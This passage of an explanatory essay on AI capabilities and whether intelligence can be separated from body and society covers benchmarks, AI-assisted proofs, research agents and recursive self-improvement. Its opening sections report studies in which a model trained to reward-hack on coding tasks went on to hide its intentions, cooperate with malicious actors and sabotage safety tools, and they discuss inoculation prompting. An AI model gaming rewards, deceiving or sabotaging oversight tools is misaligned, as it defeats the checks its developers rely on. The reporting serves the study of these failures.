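In Betley's experiment, the models imitated examples that researchers had chosen. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a more natural route called reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing what the reward was for. For example, a student who steals the answer key gets the marks without learning the subject.

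The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. After the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and sabotage work. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that the tasks came from the development of Claude, and that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

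The tasks were realistic, but the hints were not entirely realistic. Without the hints, a model might have taken longer to find the same tricks, or might not have found them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often models learn to cheat.

Strict warnings against cheating during training made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. This misbehaviour was less common when the instructions presented cheating as acceptable. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats after a warning is also disobeying, so each reward strengthens disobedience as well as cheating. If the instructions allow cheating, the model can earn the same reward without disobeying.

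This method, which researchers call inoculation prompting, has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that certain prompts can still bring out the bad behaviour in inoculated models. In experiments that didn't involve emergent misalignment, the method made two of six models more likely to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The paper also describes three mitigations that reduced misalignment, but the misalignment that remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them harmless.

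### The same skill with a different character

These experiments are evidence against the assumption that developers can add an ability to a language model without changing anything else. Some models that learned to write insecure code or cheat on programming tasks also changed in ways nobody had trained them to. This is probably because the models had learned from human text, in which deceiving a customer and lying in conversation often go together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly argues that the training draws on a persona already present in the model.

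But the link between skill and character isn't fixed. *Inoculation Prompting* found that models trained on insecure code presented as teaching examples wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the same code without that explanation. Two models could therefore have similar narrow skills but behave very differently on ordinary questions. This fits Bostrom's claim that one ability can go with different goals, and counts against the view that ability and goals can never be separated.

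This is only weak support for Bostrom, however. Betley's models showed bad tendencies in some answers and not in others, whereas Bostrom writes about final goals that an agent pursues consistently. Both kinds of model were also first trained on the same human text, so neither comes close to a mind that cares only about paperclips. Even if every language model turned out to link skill with character, a machine that learned in some other way might not.

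For developers, the thesis matters more as a claim about training than as a claim about possible minds. When they teach a model to find security flaws, they can't assume that it will treat people as it did before, so they have to test its behaviour on unrelated questions, including ones that resemble the new training material.

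## What AI systems in use can do alone, and what they depend on

AI systems now do a great deal of intellectual work without bodies. Their record is mainly evidence about whether intelligence can operate separately from body, society and environment, because we can see which abilities work without help and which fail.

### Mathematics, paid work and the laboratory

People who doubt language models can no longer point to the models' poor mathematics, as they used to according to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks, and reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

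The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection between them, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But even if 42% of the hardest problems were faulty and GPT-5 Pro got no credit for them, it would have solved only about 22% of the sound ones.

AI has also helped to solve problems that people had been unable to solve. El País, in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The full proof has more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every deduction, and several independent programs accepted it within a week. Three days after Alpöge's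 announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which expressions a computer can calculate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cautions that no full review by human mathematicians is on public record yet.

Such successes are a selection from many attempts. When OpenAI announced in the summer that Astra had solved ten open problems, one of its researchers added that they had tried other major problems without success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this kind of selection by fixing a list of 68 open problems in advance. Each AI model had $300 to spend on each problem and no human help. Astra solved about two of them, or 3%. No mathematician had solved any of the 68, so this score doesn't make Astra worse than a mathematician, but people still add something when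 they choose the problem and decide how long to keep trying.

Mathematics, like the puzzles that Newell and Simon began with, is also a subject in which a body helps very little. The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, consisting of 240 real commissions that clients had given to freelancers. El País reports that in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of them, compared with 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. The agent receives the client's request and all the necessary files, so someone has already worked out what the client needs, which may be a large part of the job. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi) complains that OpenAI's November model solves extremely hard problems but often can't tell what the user wanted.

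All of this work takes place on a computer, but an experiment in November also involved a laboratory. A preliminary version of GPT-6.2 proposed small proteins that might attach to five biological targets linked to cancer and immune disorders, and specialised software helped to complete and select the designs. A laboratory then tested 322 of them, and 35 attached to the intended target. The model could propose proteins without a body, but it depended on people and laboratory equipment to make and test them, and nobody could know beforehand which ones would attach.

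### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. Ordinary people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another on the same games.

The difference was in the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

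| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that a widely repeated comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, is misleading because the two scores come from different harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of the same two features on Sol. The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, though that is a vendor's figure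 for its own product.

A critic can fairly take this as evidence that a system's intelligence cannot be measured on its own. With the same weights, Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, so it has no single score by itself, much as Barack and Jaegle would expect. The result is weaker evidence that intelligence depends on an environment or a society, because the adapter gave Astra only its own earlier thinking. A chess player who forgot every thought after each move and had only her notes to go on would also play badly, but for lack of memory rather than society. Clark and Chalmers might well count the stored reasoning as part of the system's mind, like Otto's notebook. In that case the adapter is part of the intelligence, and the whole system can still be separated from everything else.

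ARC Prize, which designed the games, had expected that even an AI that solved them would need more moves than people do, because people learn more from each move. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as a baseline. With the adapter, however, Astra needed fewer moves than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, needing few moves counts for more than a high score does.

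In another setup, Astra could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that no algorithm can find new uses for things as organisms do. Building tools for a game that nobody has explained comes close to what they rule out, but the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the open-ended situations they had in mind. ARC Prize gives the same reason for not calling Astra a general intelligence. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date the creation of general intelligence to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

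### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies would like their systems to do AI research, and they have begun to publish figures on how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) complete research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
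| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents still fail on most tasks that would take a person more than two hours, and OpenAI describes people as "still central". But their success rate on these longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff.

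Anthropic, using a slightly different measure, said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

Both companies are judging their own products. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran an outside test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, more money for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

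The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

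The agents could send drafts to other AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Those reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to start again, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, critics should improve reasoning, but these agents had critics throughout and still lacked the judgement to tell a fatal objection from a minor one.

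Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and got similar failures. But two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, as they acknowledge. Stronger models have come out since. The experiment shows that in mid-2026 people contributed to research mostly by choosing worthwhile questions and recognising dead ends. It gives no reason to think that a system needs a body or a childhood to learn to do these things.

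### Good's argument and Chollet's objection

If AI could do all of this research alone, its progress might speed up enormously. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this in 1965:

1. Suppose a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.
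4. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves people far behind.

This argument relies on separability more heavily than any other. It assumes that a designer can increase a machine's intelligence by working on the machine, without improving its surroundings, social contact or experience of the world. It also assumes that each increase makes the next one possible.

Chollet disputed the first assumption in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is situational. A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and improving the brain alone soon stops helping because something else becomes the limit. Most people with extremely high IQs, for example, never solve an important problem. He added that most human intelligence lies outside individual brains, in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation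 improves itself, since science produces better instruments for doing science, but in his view progress has been roughly steady even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

Yudkowsky replied a few days later. He pointed out that chimpanzees live on the same planet as people but have not built rockets, so a difference between brains can matter enormously even in the same environment. He also rejected Chollet's appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem because the real world has regularities.

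Yudkowsky's comparison shows that better brains can achieve much more in the same world. But people needed a very long time and a great deal of accumulated culture to get from better brains to rockets, which is close to Chollet's point. Chollet's argument about science also has a gap, because science has so far depended on human brains, which have hardly changed in that time. An AI that improved the researchers themselves would add a feedback loop that the history of science doesn't include.

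### An explosion of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) develop the social side of Chollet's objection. They call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational", so no single quantity could rise far past the human level. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, not from better individual minds. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. With writing and bureaucracy, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts for a system whose larger function he didn't understand. They expect the next leap to grow "like a city", as billions of people work with an even larger number of AI agents.

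Evans and his two colleagues base part of their case on a study by Kim and colleagues of inner conversations in reasoning models, which two of the three also worked on. But Gandhi and colleagues' experiment showed that a single voice that checks its work can produce much the same benefit. The historical examples are stronger evidence, but they involve brains that nobody could copy or redesign. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI agent can copy itself and give each copy part of a task. A company of such copies would be a society that might contain no people.

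So an intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence is relational, because Good's argument works just as well if the "machine" is a thousand cooperating programs. Evans and colleagues insist that humans will remain involved, but they mainly argue that people should build institutions in which humans and AI systems check one another's power. That gives a reason to keep people involved but doesn't show that the systems would stop improving without them.

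### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the dispute into a question about numbers. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep speeding up without any more human researchers or computers. In their model, it can if

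$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. The last term is how much better algorithms raise a model's capabilities, which they measure in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The middle term is how much each extra point adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

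The estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI had no clear effect on how much engineers got done. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which makes the product about 0.6. Each improvement therefore leads to another roughly 0.6 times as large, so the loop speeds up progress but fades unless people keep adding researchers and computers.

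Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, since engineers tend to overestimate the help they get. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that more capable models earn, which pays for more computers that help to build better models.

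Good was therefore too quick to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even for a machine that is excellent at research, each new idea might be harder to discover than the last, or experiments might have to wait for scarce computers. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and computing power to a problem will bring more repetition and waste. These limits fit Chollet's claim that something outside the brain becomes the bottleneck. But his objection doesn't settle how much the bottleneck limits progress, and a product of 0.6 that is rising could still reach 1.

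The loop in this model also requires little general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop could speed up on narrow capabilities alone, producing systems that are excellent at mathematics and programming but much weaker at messier work. Astra's strengths are already uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Such an acceleration would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that intelligence is one quantity.

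It also would not show that AI can do without people. The condition only requires that the number of human researchers stops growing, so a loop could pass the threshold while people still chose the questions and decided which results to trust. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a stricter standard, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says that AI has not reached it.
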